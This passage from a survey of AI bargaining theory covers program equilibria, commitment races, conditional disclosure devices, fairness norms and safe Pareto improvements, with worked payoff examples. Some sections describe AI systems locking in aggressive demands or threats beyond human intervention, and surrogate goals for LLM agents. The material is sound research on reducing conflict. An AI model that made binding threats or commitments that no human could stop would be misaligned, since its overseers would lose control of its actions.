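The high rate of agreement may not carry over to Chicken, because none of these experiments let both sides expect to win outright if they refuse to sign, as two companies can when each believes the other will back down. In ContractSim, both sides know in advance that they will keep the money they started with if the talks fail. In the social dilemmas, each model can predict that the others will defect without a device. The board game is a partial exception, since players without a contract can still trade and might disagree about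 how the trading would go.

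## Why binding commitments do not settle which equilibrium is played

Taking turns at the loading dock is only one of many arrangements that programs can make stable in Chicken. By the folk theorem for programs, any arrangement that gives each company at least its minimax payoff of 1 can be stable.

Suppose both companies submit a program that dares against anything except an exact copy of itself. Between copies, the second representative always swerves and the first dares with probability *a*, so the companies expect 3 + 2*a* and 3 - 2*a*. As *a* rises from 0 to 1, the expected payoffs move from (3, 3) to (5, 1), and swapping the roles covers the divisions from (3, 3) to (1, 5). All of these divisions are efficient, because the payoffs always add up to 6. They are also program equilibria, since a company that submits anything else faces Dare and gets at most 1. Wasteful arrangements can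 be equilibria too. If the program makes both representatives dare with probability 0.4, the talks collapse 16% of the time and each company expects only 1.08, but neither can gain by deviating.

The companies now need compatible programs instead of compatible actions. If the first submits the program for (5, 1) and the second submits the program for (1, 5), the texts don't match, both representatives dare, and each company gets -9. A more tolerant way of comparing programs wouldn't help, because the companies are asking for different outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld see this as a general limit on folk theorems. Commitments can make any of the efficient outcomes stable, but to agree on a particular one, the players may first have to agree on how the game would go by default.

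DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that more capable AI may not remove the difficulty. New technology can supply the enforcement that players lack in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken the obstacle is the other player, who may have the same technology.

### Reasonable beliefs and incompatible programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Scheduling Game. Two principals let AI assistants arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot.

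| What the assistants choose | First principal's payoff | Second principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both choose slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both choose slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **Different slots** | 0 | 0 |

The first principal wants slot 1 and the second wants slot 2. Slot 3 is nobody's favourite, but both would rather meet then than not at all. Consider two programs the second principal might submit:

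- Unyielding: always choose slot 2.
- Flexible: choose slot 1 if the other program's text is "always choose slot 1". Otherwise, choose slot 2.

The flexible program seems the more sensible of the two, because it holds out for slot 2 against an opponent that might give way and avoids a clash with one that certainly won't. The first principal therefore has some reason to expect it.

Suppose she thinks the other program is flexible with probability *q* and unyielding otherwise. If she submits "always choose slot 1", she gets 3 against the flexible program and nothing against the unyielding one, so she expects 3*q*. If she submits "always choose slot 2", she gets 1 in either case. Insisting on slot 1 is better for her if *q* is above 1/3. If the second principal reasons the same way about her, he submits "always choose slot 2", and they both get nothing.

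Two flexible programs would have done no better. Each yields only to an inflexible program, so the first assistant chooses slot 1 and the second chooses slot 2.

Program equilibrium excludes this failure by definition. If the first principal knew the other program was unyielding, she would switch to slot 2 and get 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore use a weaker concept, *subjective equilibrium*, in which each player's program is the best one given that player's beliefs, which can be wrong.

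In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni considers several arguments that highly capable players will have accurate beliefs about each other, and finds them unconvincing. Players can study each other's past behaviour, but the record may come from dealings with much lower stakes, and the other side may have since changed its beliefs about its opponents. Players can also ask what they would do in the other's place, but this works only if they reason alike, and players can reason differently without making any clear mistake. DiGiovanni quotes an argument by Pearce (1984) that putting yourself in an opponent's position reveals the opponent's choice only if there is just one rational choice.

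The Scheduling Game shows that sensible players can fail in this way, but it doesn't show how often they will. The risk depends heavily on the payoffs. A principal who insists here gives up a payoff of 1 for a chance of 3, so she needs only moderate confidence that the other will yield. If her payoff from a failed meeting were −9, she would need to be over 83% sure.

### Disagreement about the default

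A joint agreement prevents mismatched programs because both companies sign the same text. But a company that expects the other to back down may refuse to toss a coin for the dock. If it intends to dare and thinks the other will back down with probability *s*, it expects 5*s* - 9(1 - *s*) = 14*s* - 9 without an agreement. This is more than the 3 it expects from the coin toss if *s* is above 6/7, or about 86%. If a collapse were worth 0 instead of -9, the threshold would be 60%.

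A biased lottery can satisfy one confident company if the other is pessimistic. Suppose the first company expects 4.5 by default and the second expects 1. A lottery that gives the first company the dock 15 times in 16 is worth 4.75 to the first and 1.25 to the second, so both gain by signing. No lottery works if their expectations add up to more than 6. If both companies expect 4.5, at least one is too optimistic, but each can believe that the other is the one who is wrong.

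Companies whose true expectations are compatible may still fail to agree, because each can gain by exaggerating. Suppose each states what it expects by default, and they then split whatever remains of the 6 equally. Both privately expect 8/3, the value of the mixed equilibrium, so each gets 3 if both are honest. If the first company claims to expect 3.2 and the second is honest, the first gets about 3.27 and the second about 2.73. If both claim 3.2, the claims total more than 6, so the deal falls through.

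Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that in Chicken, each player might claim to expect its favourite equilibrium whatever it really believes, since the claim supports its demand that the other swerve. Such claims are hard to check. If the companies reach an agreement, nobody finds out what would have happened without one.

### Commitment races

A company can make its claim more convincing by binding its representative to Dare, which gives it a reason to do so before the other company does. Kokotajlo (2019) calls the resulting contest a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. It arises among agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences, because such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and give in to threats they believe. Committing first does not guarantee a win, because the other side must learn of the commitment before making its own.

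Suppose each company can bind its representative immediately, but the other company finds out only after a delay. If one company binds its representative while the other waits, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. If both wait, they sign the agreement to toss a coin and expect 3 each. If both bind during the delay, each gets -9. These are the payoffs of Chicken again, with "bind" in place of "dare" and "wait" in place of "swerve". A company gains by binding its representative if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is less than 1 in 6.

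DiGiovanni describes a similar case in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify the other's commitment. Both may lock in the demand before either discovers that the other has done so.

A race also leads to worse commitments. Kokotajlo points out that all the agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that some threats may be credible only if no human can intervene. This gives principals a reason to hand the decision to an AI agent, and then nobody can stop it from acting on a false alarm.

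How serious the problem is remains unclear. Kokotajlo describes the argument as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", and accepts that in most ordinary situations agents resist threats to protect their reputations, just as someone who hands over their lunch money to one bully can expect more bullying. But the stakes may sometimes be too high for reputation to matter, and an AI system can adopt a drastic commitment just by changing its code. In the 2023 essay, DiGiovanni expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones because more opponents will accept them, but is not confident that the risk of conflict will deter every AI system.

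### Delaying, softening and revising commitments

Checking the other side's commitment before making one's own can help a party avoid a clash, but DiGiovanni's essay on equilibrium explains why it can also leave that party worse off. Suppose Alice registers her program on a trusted server and Bob can read it before he chooses his own. Alice can write a program that demands more if Bob has read it, because reading it suggests that he intends to adapt to her demands. Bob may then prefer to commit without reading it, even though this risks a conflict.

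Bob could instead commit to lowering his demand if it is incompatible with Alice's, as the flexible program in the Scheduling Game does. This commitment has the same weakness as that program, because Alice has a strong reason to make a high demand if she expects Bob to give way. The two AI systems that each demand 60% could also make their demands revocable, but each may fear that the other would exploit this.

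Another possibility is to commit to only part of a plan. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), an agent can accept some constraints early, such as a norm of impartiality or a rule for how its successor will bargain, and settle the details once it knows more. In the meantime, the other side might commit to a high demand to try to influence those details. The agent could prevent this by visibly refusing to learn about the other's commitments until its own plan is complete. But if both sides do this, neither can adjust to the other.

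An agent might also revise a commitment when it discovers something it had not thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study this in *Open-minded updatelessness*. An *updateless* agent follows the plan it would have wanted to commit to at the outset, even if it would now do better by departing from that plan. In their version of Chicken, Alice faces an opponent who can predict her plan. She gets 0 if the opponent swerves, -1 if she swerves while the opponent dares, and -10 if they crash. She plans to dare whatever happens, because an opponent who foresees this will swerve.

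Then the opponent dares anyway, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some opponents might dare no matter what. If she thinks she should have given this a probability above 1/10 from the start, swerving would have been the better plan, so she switches to it. However, an ordinary opponent who foresees this can dare to make her switch. Refusing to reconsider protects Alice against this trick but makes her crash into opponents who really won't swerve. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the plan that looks best given what it has discovered. They prefer that the agent follow that plan, even though doing so sometimes leaves it open to exploitation.

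Updatelessness doesn't end the race either, according to DiGiovanni's 2023 essay. Two updateless agents may both ignore information about each other's demands because responding to it would weaken their bargaining positions. They then play a simultaneous game of Chicken, in which each will dare if it was confident enough from the start that the other would swerve.

A shared registry could impose a cooling-off period on every commitment. If both companies had filed a commitment to Dare, each would see the clash while it could still withdraw, and a rule could require the later filer to do so. This might well prevent a collapse, but the rule would reward the faster company. The registry would also fail if companies could bind their representatives elsewhere. The companies would therefore have to agree on the registry and its rules before the race began.

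### Private information

So far, both sides have known each other's payoffs. If they don't, they may fail to reach an agreement even when they could settle on a way of dividing the gains. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) illustrate this with two countries on the brink of war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong, but country 1 does not.

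Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.2 if weak and 0.6 if strong. Country 2 then expects 0.1 from war if weak and 0.5 if strong, and accepts any offer at least that good. Country 1 can offer 0.5, which country 2 will accept either way, or 0.1, which it will accept only if weak. If country 2 is strong and refuses, country 1 expects 0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3 from the war. If country 1 thinks there is a 1/4 chance that country 2 is strong, the low offer is worth 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.75 to it, more than the 0.5 it would keep with the high offer. It therefore makes the low offer, and they go to war if country 2 is strong.

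If country 2 is strong, it could prove this by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could attack. Proving its strength would raise country 1's offer only to 0.5, which is no more than country 2 expects from war, so country 2 has no reason to take the risk.

With a *conditional disclosure device*, country 2 reveals its secrets only if country 1 has already committed to using them as agreed. Suppose both countries commit to a split that gives country 2 a share of 0.1 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, and country 1 also promises not to attack the weak point. If country 2 is strong, each country gets 0.1 more than it would from war. Country 1's expected payoff before it learns whether country 2 is weak or strong rises from 0.75 to 0.775.

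Forges (2013) had already proved a folk theorem for commitments under private information, but in a setting where players cannot verify what others say about themselves. Agreements must then be *incentive compatible*, meaning that nobody gains by lying about their private information. The split above is not incentive compatible, because a weak country would claim to be strong to get 0.6 instead of 0.1. In some bargaining problems, no efficient agreement is incentive compatible.

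DiGiovanni and Clifton remove this restriction by making disclosure verifiable. Each device reveals its owner's information only to players who have submitted the agreed devices. If everyone has submitted one, the devices carry out the agreed plan. If one player has not, the others share information among themselves and punish that player. They tell it nothing, because a better-informed deviator might escape the punishment. Such devices can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player, whatever its private information, at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

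DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt the grounded program for this purpose, so that players don't need matching devices. With a small probability ε, the program discloses its information or cooperates without first checking the others, which makes it slightly exploitable. If the highest payoff in the game is 1 and ε is 0.01, a deviating player can gain at most about 0.02.

The results depend on strong assumptions. The players must start with the same probabilities for each other's private information, share a trusted source of random numbers, and be able to verify both the disclosures and the commitments. Reading the other side's program might also reveal its private information before the conditions for disclosure are met. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping this information in a separate module, or letting copies of the two AI systems inspect each other inside a secure box that erases its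 contents if a copy tries to leak information.

They also acknowledge that conditional disclosure does not solve the selection problem. If country 2 is strong, both countries do at least as well under any split that gives country 1 between 0.3 and 0.5 as they would in a war. Once they know the truth about each other's armies, they can still fight over which of these splits to choose.

### Fairness norms and bargaining solutions

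People often settle such questions with a *focal point*, a solution that stands out to everyone involved. In the warehouse version of Chicken, the two companies are in identical positions, so taking turns or tossing a fair coin is an obvious candidate. A norm can also sustain itself once enough companies follow it. If a company expects most others to insist on an equal division and refuse anything less, it does best to ask for an equal division too.

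Norms give less guidance when the sides differ. Suppose the companies also share a crane for 12 hours a day. Each hour is worth 1 to the company that uses it, but the second company has work for only 6 hours. Neither can use the crane unless they agree. Two well-known rules recommend different divisions:

- The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the default. It gives each company 6 hours, for a product of 36.
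- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. It gives the first company 8 of a possible 12 hours and the second 4 of a possible 6.

Both rules are impartial, but each company has an obvious favourite. If the first binds its representative to demand 8 hours and the second binds its own to demand 6, the demands add up to 14 and the crane stands idle. Kokotajlo imagines a more serious case, in which two AI systems commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Each set out only to defend itself, but they meet years later and end up at war.

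The rules also need a default. If both companies in Chicken accept the minimax payoffs as the default, both rules recommend (3, 3). But if the first company insists that the default is (5, 1), there is no gain to divide. A bargaining solution can't resolve a disagreement about the default, because it takes the default as given.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, has proposed a way to limit the damage from disagreements about fairness. Each side starts with the outcome it considers fair, then offers a series of alternatives, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side than the one before. In the crane dispute, the first company might offer to give up 1 hour for every 0.1 hours it takes from the second company, and the second might make concessions on the same terms. They would meet at about 5.8 hours for the first company and 3.8 for the second. More than two hours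 would be wasted, but this is much better than an idle crane. Neither company gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. If the first demanded 9 hours at the start, it would end up with about 5.7.

The procedure works only if both sides adopt it. As DiGiovanni notes in the 2023 essay, a side that expects its opponent to give in may refuse to adopt it. It may also worry that the opponent will demand more once the procedure has made conflict less harmful. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure, which is hard.

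The same essay objects to the common advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones. The advice assumes either that nearly everyone will follow it or that others will adapt to whoever does. But a company that follows the advice is deliberately refusing to adapt to aggressive opponents, and those opponents may refuse to adapt for the same reason. Anatol Rapoport's old argument that rational players in the same position will choose alike is of limited help, even for AI systems that share a theory of rational choice, because they may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or start with different expectations about their opponents.

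Some evidence suggests that different kinds of representatives bargain differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and specially built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, which others often rejected. The language models were more conservative, and did about as well as the people while trading differently. This is a reason not to assume that such agents share a norm, though the study doesn't show that they would clash over a single indivisible prize.

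AI developers could try to establish a norm before any dispute arises by writing it into public rules for how their models bargain. This would probably work best where the sides' positions are similar and every impartial rule gives the same answer. In cases like the crane, developers would prefer different rules depending on which company their customers usually resemble. The companies could avoid this dispute with an agreement that leaves each of them at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone. They could accept such an agreement without sharing a forecast or an idea of fairness.

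## Safe Pareto improvements through changed instructions

Oesterheld and Conitzer call such an agreement a *safe Pareto improvement*. The principals who sign it change what their representatives may do and what the representatives aim for, but they do not choose an outcome.

### Two commissions and a desert

Their main example is a dispute between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, over an oil-rich desert. Each country's commission has four options. It can raise an army, either to annex the desert (Invade) or only to protect its own territory (Defend). Without an army, it can send only the country's leader to demand the desert (Claim), or do nothing (Abstain). If only one country has an army, it can invade the other. Aliceland chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

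| | Invade | Defend | Claim | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invade** | -3, -3 | 2, 0 | 5, -5 | 5, -5 |
| **Defend** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, -5 | 5, -5 |
| **Claim** | -5, 5 | -5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Abstain** | -5, 5 | -5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both options with an army strictly dominate both options without one, so competent commissions will only consider Invade and Defend. The remaining four outcomes form a game of Chicken in which war breaks out if both countries invade. In two of its equilibria, one country invades and the other defends. In a third, each invades with probability 1/4. The parliaments can't tell which of these to expect, or whether the commissions will reach an equilibrium at all.

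The parliaments could agree that neither will raise an army and that each will get 1. But a parliament that expects the other commission to back down expects to get 2, so it would refuse.

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose a different agreement. Each commission must choose between Claim and Abstain, and must treat the outcome in which both claim as if it were a war with a loss of 3 for each country. The parliaments could pay their commissions accordingly. Each outcome of the original game then has a counterpart in the new one.

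| Original outcome | Countries' payoffs | New outcome | Payoffs the commissions act on | Countries' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both invade | -3, -3 | Both claim | -3, -3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland invades, Bobbesia defends | 2, 0 | Aliceland claims, Bobbesia abstains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland defends, Bobbesia invades | 0, 2 | Aliceland abstains, Bobbesia claims | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both defend | 1, 1 | Both abstain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

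The commissions face the same decision as before, with the options renamed. If they would have gone to war, they now make rival claims, and each country gets 1 instead of -3. Nothing changes in the other three cases. A parliament that was confident of getting 2 can be just as confident now, so it has no reason to refuse. If the commissions would have played the mixed equilibrium, the agreement raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1, but the parliaments don't need to know this to sign.

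The false value of -3 is essential. If the commissions acted on the countries' true payoffs, claiming would strictly dominate abstaining, since it earns 1 instead of 0 against a claim and 2 instead of 1 against abstention. Both would always claim, and each country would get 1, the outcome that a confident parliament has already rejected.

The agreement must bind both countries, so each could submit a program that plays the new game if the other country submits an analogous program, and invades if it does not. The program can contain the command "play this game as well as you can", which a capable representative carries out in its own way. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such programs can implement any safe Pareto improvement in a program equilibrium if the original instructions would give each player at least their minimax payoff.

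### The definition and its two assumptions

Let Π(Γ) be the outcome the representatives reach when they play game Γ, and let *u* give the principals' true payoffs. A game Γˢ, in which the representatives may have fewer actions and different objectives, is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) with certainty

for every principal. It is a strict one if some principal also has a positive probability of getting more. The principals don't need to put probabilities on how their representatives will play. They prefer Γˢ because it does at least as well under every account of the representatives' behaviour that they consider possible.

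If the representatives might behave in any way at all, almost no change to their instructions qualifies as a safe Pareto improvement, because they might play well in one game and badly in another. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore make two assumptions about how representatives behave.

1. *Elimination.* Representatives never take a strictly dominated action, and removing such an action from a game does not change how they play it.
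2. *Isomorphism.* If two games have the same structure and neither contains a strictly dominated action, representatives play them in the same way.

Two games have the same structure, or are *isomorphic*, if the players' actions in one can be matched with their actions in the other so that each player's payoffs in one game equal their payoffs in the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This rescaling doesn't change the player's preferences between gambles. In the shorter conference version of their paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer required identical payoffs for simplicity, but considered the looser condition extremely plausible.

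A game can be isomorphic to itself in more than one way. For example, one can match Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock without changing the structure of Rock-Paper-Scissors. If the isomorphism assumption required players' choices to follow every such matching, a player who chose Rock would also have to choose Paper in the same game. The assumption therefore requires only that their choices follow at least one matching. This is enough because if one matching between two games makes every outcome at least as good for everyone, every matching between them does.

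### Proving an improvement by a chain of correspondences

To combine the assumptions, Oesterheld and Conitzer define an *outcome correspondence*. They write Γ ∼_Φ Γ′ if, whenever the representatives would reach outcome *a* in Γ, they would reach one of the outcomes in the set Φ(*a*) in Γ′. If Φ(*a*) is empty, the representatives never reach *a* in Γ. If one correspondence links Γ to Γ′ and another links Γ′ to Γ″, applying them in turn links Γ to Γ″.

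For the desert, the proof goes as follows.

1. Let Γ be the full game and Γ′ the game with only Invade and Defend. By elimination, the representatives play both in the same way. Φ leaves the four outcomes without Claim or Abstain unchanged and assigns the empty set to the other twelve.
2. Let Γˢ be the game in the new instructions. It is isomorphic to Γ′, with Claim in place of Invade and Abstain in place of Defend. By the isomorphism assumption, a correspondence Ψ links each outcome of Γ′ to its counterpart.
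3. Chaining Φ and Ψ links Γ to Γˢ. The outcome in which both invade leads to the one in which both claim, which is better for both countries. The other three possible outcomes lead to counterparts with the same payoffs.
4. Every possible outcome of Γ therefore leads to one that is at least as good for both countries, so Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement.

Conversely, if Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement, one can let Φ(*a*) contain every outcome of Γˢ that is at least as good as *a* for everyone. This Φ is a valid correspondence, so looking for safe Pareto improvements is the same as looking for correspondences that never make anyone worse off.

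### Improvements that only one principal makes

Sometimes only one principal needs to change its instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource and must each choose project 1 or project 2. They do best by choosing the same project, but their owners prefer different projects. Robot 1 can also steal from the resource, and robot 2 can restrict access to it. Stealing strictly dominates honest use, so robot 1 steals, and robot 2 restricts access in response.

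The first owner can forbid Robot 1 from stealing and tell it to value each combination of projects as if it were still stealing under restricted access. Robot 2 keeps its instructions, but now does better by allowing free access. The owners' payoffs change as follows.

| Projects chosen by robots 1 and 2 | Theft and restricted access | Honest use and free access |
|---|---|---|
| **1 and 1** | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
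| **1 and 2** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| **2 and 1** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **2 and 2** | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Robot 1 still acts on its old payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and 4, while robot 2's payoffs have all risen by 1. The choice of projects therefore has the same structure as before, and both owners gain however the robots choose.

An owner with this much power over its robot could bind it to honest work on project 2. Robot 2 would then follow, and the first owner would get 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the second owner may have a reputation for resisting coercion, or an instinct to punish unfairness. Neither would give the second owner a reason to resist a change that leaves it better off.

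### How hard it is to find an improvement

To look for an improvement of this kind, one first removes the strictly dominated actions, which is quick, and then matches each remaining action with an action of the original game so that every outcome leads to an outcome at least as good for everyone. In the desert game, each country can match its two remaining actions with its four original actions in 12 ways, which makes 144 combinations. If each player had 20 actions and 10 remained, there would be about 4.5 × 10²³ combinations.

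Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an improvement exists is *NP-complete*, even with two players. Checking a proposed matching is quick, but no known method finds one in every game in polynomial time. Such a method would also give a polynomial-time way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The result applies when the game is given as a complete payoff table, the principals can only remove actions and change objectives, and the improvement has to follow from the two assumptions. The search is manageable even in large games if only a few actions survive the first step.

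The rarity of safe Pareto improvements may be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of finding them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld searched 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player, and found improvements through changed objectives in only 6.4% of them. Random games are a poor model of real disputes, but the method also can't help in any game where no action is strictly dominated. The new game then has to use all the original actions, so it only rearranges the original outcomes. Each player's payoffs have the same total as before, so one outcome can't improve unless another gets worse.

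The warehouse companies' game of Chicken has this problem. The companies can improve on it by changing their representatives' objectives only if there is a milder way to insist on the loading dock, one the representatives would not choose by default.

### A general theory of safe improvements

The same reasoning applies to anyone who chooses which game others will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a friend who picks a game for Alice and Bob. Suppose the options are a version of Chicken and the same game with every payoff doubled and then increased by 4. If no payoff in the original is below -4, the friend can choose the new version without predicting which equilibrium Alice and Bob will play.

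In the general theory, each game is a variable, its possible outcomes are the values the variable can take, and each correspondence is a constraint on a pair of variables. Together these form a *binary constraint structure*. A satisfying assignment picks one outcome for every game and obeys all the constraints. Game Y is a *safe improvement* on game X if Y's outcome is at least as good as X's in every satisfying assignment. The comparison can use one player's preferences, everyone's, or those of an outsider such as a market designer.

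If the constraints can be arbitrary, deciding whether one game on a finite list safely improves on another is co-NP-complete. One assignment of outcomes that satisfies the constraints and makes the first game worse refutes the claim, but confirming it requires ruling out every such assignment. With arbitrary constraints, chaining correspondences can also miss valid conclusions. For example, suppose four games can each end in red, green or blue, and the constraints require that no two end in the same colour. These constraints cannot all be satisfied, but chaining cannot show this because any three of the games can end in different colours.

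Chaining finds everything if the constraints are *max-closed*. This means one can rank each game's outcomes so that whenever a constraint allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair made up of the higher-ranked outcome from each game. Constraints based on elimination and isomorphism meet this condition, so a computer can quickly compare any games on a given list. This is compatible with the earlier hardness result, because the principals in that setting have far too many possible instructions to list. The 2025 paper also extends that result from improvements that a particular set of inference rules could derive to all improvements that follow from the two assumptions.

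### Whether representatives would play both games alike

The result depends on both assumptions. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the assumptions are at least consistent by imagining that each representative owns a book with one page for every possible structure of a game without strictly dominated actions. Each page lists an action. The representative removes the dominated actions from its game, finds the page with the same structure and plays the action listed there. Such representatives satisfy both assumptions whichever actions the books list.

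Real negotiators may respond to more than a game's structure. Focal points often depend on how the options are described, and a language model might react differently to a game about armies than to one about rival claims. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that matters should be part of the game's description, so the isomorphism assumption applies only if the context matches too. This defends the assumption by narrowing it, and the context that must match includes the reason for adopting the new game.

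Suppose Aliceland's commission knows that rival claims do no real damage, and does not fully treat them as a war. It gives the true payoff of 1 a weight of *w* and the official payoff of -3 the remaining weight, so it values a clash at 4*w* - 3. If *w* is above 3/4, claiming strictly dominates abstaining for this commission. Bobbesia's commission, which follows its instructions faithfully and expects a claim, abstains. Bobbesia gets 0, although it might have got 1 or 2 in the original game, so the agreement was not safe for Bobbesia even though the countries' payoffs still add up to 2.

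The elimination assumption also requires that the representatives can't make commitments of their own, delegate to others or play the game repeatedly. Otherwise they might, for instance, cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though cooperating is strictly dominated. The principals therefore need strong powers of commitment that their representatives lack. That division is natural between a parliament and a commission, but less so between a company and an AI system that can sign contracts.

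### Verifying an objective

A country can easily see whether its neighbour has raised an army, but not what the neighbour's commission is trying to achieve. Each parliament also has a reason to cheat. If Aliceland secretly tells its commission to act on the true payoffs, the commission always claims, and Aliceland gains 1 whenever the commission would otherwise have abstained. Since the agreement permits claims, the other country can't tell from Aliceland's conduct that it has cheated.

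Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the instructions are public and binding. A published pay scale might be enough for human representatives, as long as nobody adds a secret bonus. With AI representatives, the other side would have to verify the stated objective and check that the system pursues it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using commitments that leave the objectives unchanged and that others can check afterwards.

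*Surrogate goals*, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, raise the same issue. Suppose someone might threaten an AI agent with an action that would seriously harm its principal. The principal can give the agent another goal, such as preventing the deletion of a worthless file, and have it care as much about this as about preventing the real harm. A threat against the file should then work just as well, but would do little damage if carried out.

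According to *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), the new goal must be credible to the person making the threat. That person might still ignore it, perhaps out of incompetence, and threaten the real harm. The principal may then be worse off if it has changed how the agent responds to ordinary threats. The paper therefore aims for an agent that responds the same way to both kinds of threat. Unlike a commitment never to give in, this does not hurt the other party or require the principal to judge who has the stronger bargaining position.

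### Whether a softer conflict makes bargaining harder

A milder conflict might encourage both sides to be more aggressive. The false payoff prevents this among the representatives, because a clash looks as bad to them as before, but the principals know the payoff is false and might still become more aggressive.

Suppose each parliament can appoint either a hawkish commission, which always takes the more demanding option, or a mild one, which always gives way. Without the agreement, two hawkish commissions would start a war. If both parliaments expect to sign the agreement, a hawkish commission earns 1 against another hawkish one, where a mild commission would earn 0, and 2 against a mild one, where a mild commission would earn 1. Both parliaments therefore appoint hawkish commissions, and each country gets 1. A country that would have got 2 if the agreement had never been possible is worse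 off.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's result avoids this problem by assuming the representatives are fixed. Principals could try to make this assumption hold in practice by writing the agreement around specific existing AI models and recording their cryptographic fingerprints. But a developer who foresees such agreements could still train its models to be tougher.

A principal might also worry that accepting an improvement will look like weakness and reduce its bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues respond that if two programs can't agree on an improvement, each should treat the other as it would have treated the other's original program. A program willing to improve on a bad outcome then behaves just as it otherwise would towards an unwilling opponent, so the opponent has no good reason to punish it. They adopt this as an assumption about what the players believe, and it could fail against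 an opponent who responds to any sign of flexibility by demanding more.

### Choosing among improvements

A game may have several safe Pareto improvements. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the two countries have another way to claim the desert without an army. If both claim it this way, Aliceland annexes it peacefully. Suppose this outcome is worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia, and let *q* be the probability that the original instructions would have led to war. The agreement described earlier gains each country 4*q* on average. The alternative gains Aliceland 5*q* and Bobbesia 3*q*, so Aliceland prefers the alternative and Bobbesia prefers the earlier agreement.

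The dispute resembles Chicken, but less is at stake if the countries return to their original instructions when they can't agree. Bobbesia should then hold out for the equal agreement only if it is more than 75% sure that Aliceland will accept it, whatever *q* is. The stakes are much higher if each country instead submits a program that invades unless the other program proposes the same improvement, because any disagreement over which improvement to adopt will then lead to war.

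In other cases, the principals may not know which improvement they prefer. One might mainly make war less harmful, while another mainly improves the other three outcomes. To compare them, the parliaments need to estimate how likely war is, the kind of forecast they were trying to avoid.

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge the problem but argue that a principal can benefit without solving it. It can accept any safe improvement the other side proposes, as long as that proposal cannot be safely improved further. Aliceland might then take the larger share of the gain, but Bobbesia would still do at least as well as under the original instructions. If both sides do this, one of them still has to make a proposal, but this seems a smaller problem. In a symmetric game, a symmetric improvement is an obvious one to propose.

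The players' favourite improvements through changed objectives differed in only 0.22% of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, or about one in 29 of the games that had any such improvement. This estimate treats every outcome that survives elimination as equally likely and assumes that the players know how much each improvement is worth to the other. Real principals would have private forecasts and could misstate them. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem for programs that can renegotiate. Their solution secures each player a minimum payoff without requiring the players to agree on a particular improvement.

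## Safe Pareto improvements through token games and payments

A promise about conduct is much harder to cheat on than a promise about a representative's objective. If a company promises never to take a certain action, or to pay a certain sum after a certain result, the other side can see afterwards whether it kept the promise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call these promises *ex post verifiable*, and in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* they look for safe Pareto improvements based on them. Nobody has to inspect a representative, and the principals can even play the changed game themselves. Their arguments still assume that players ignore strictly dominated actions and play games with the same structure in the same way.

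### Giving up actions and revealing defaults

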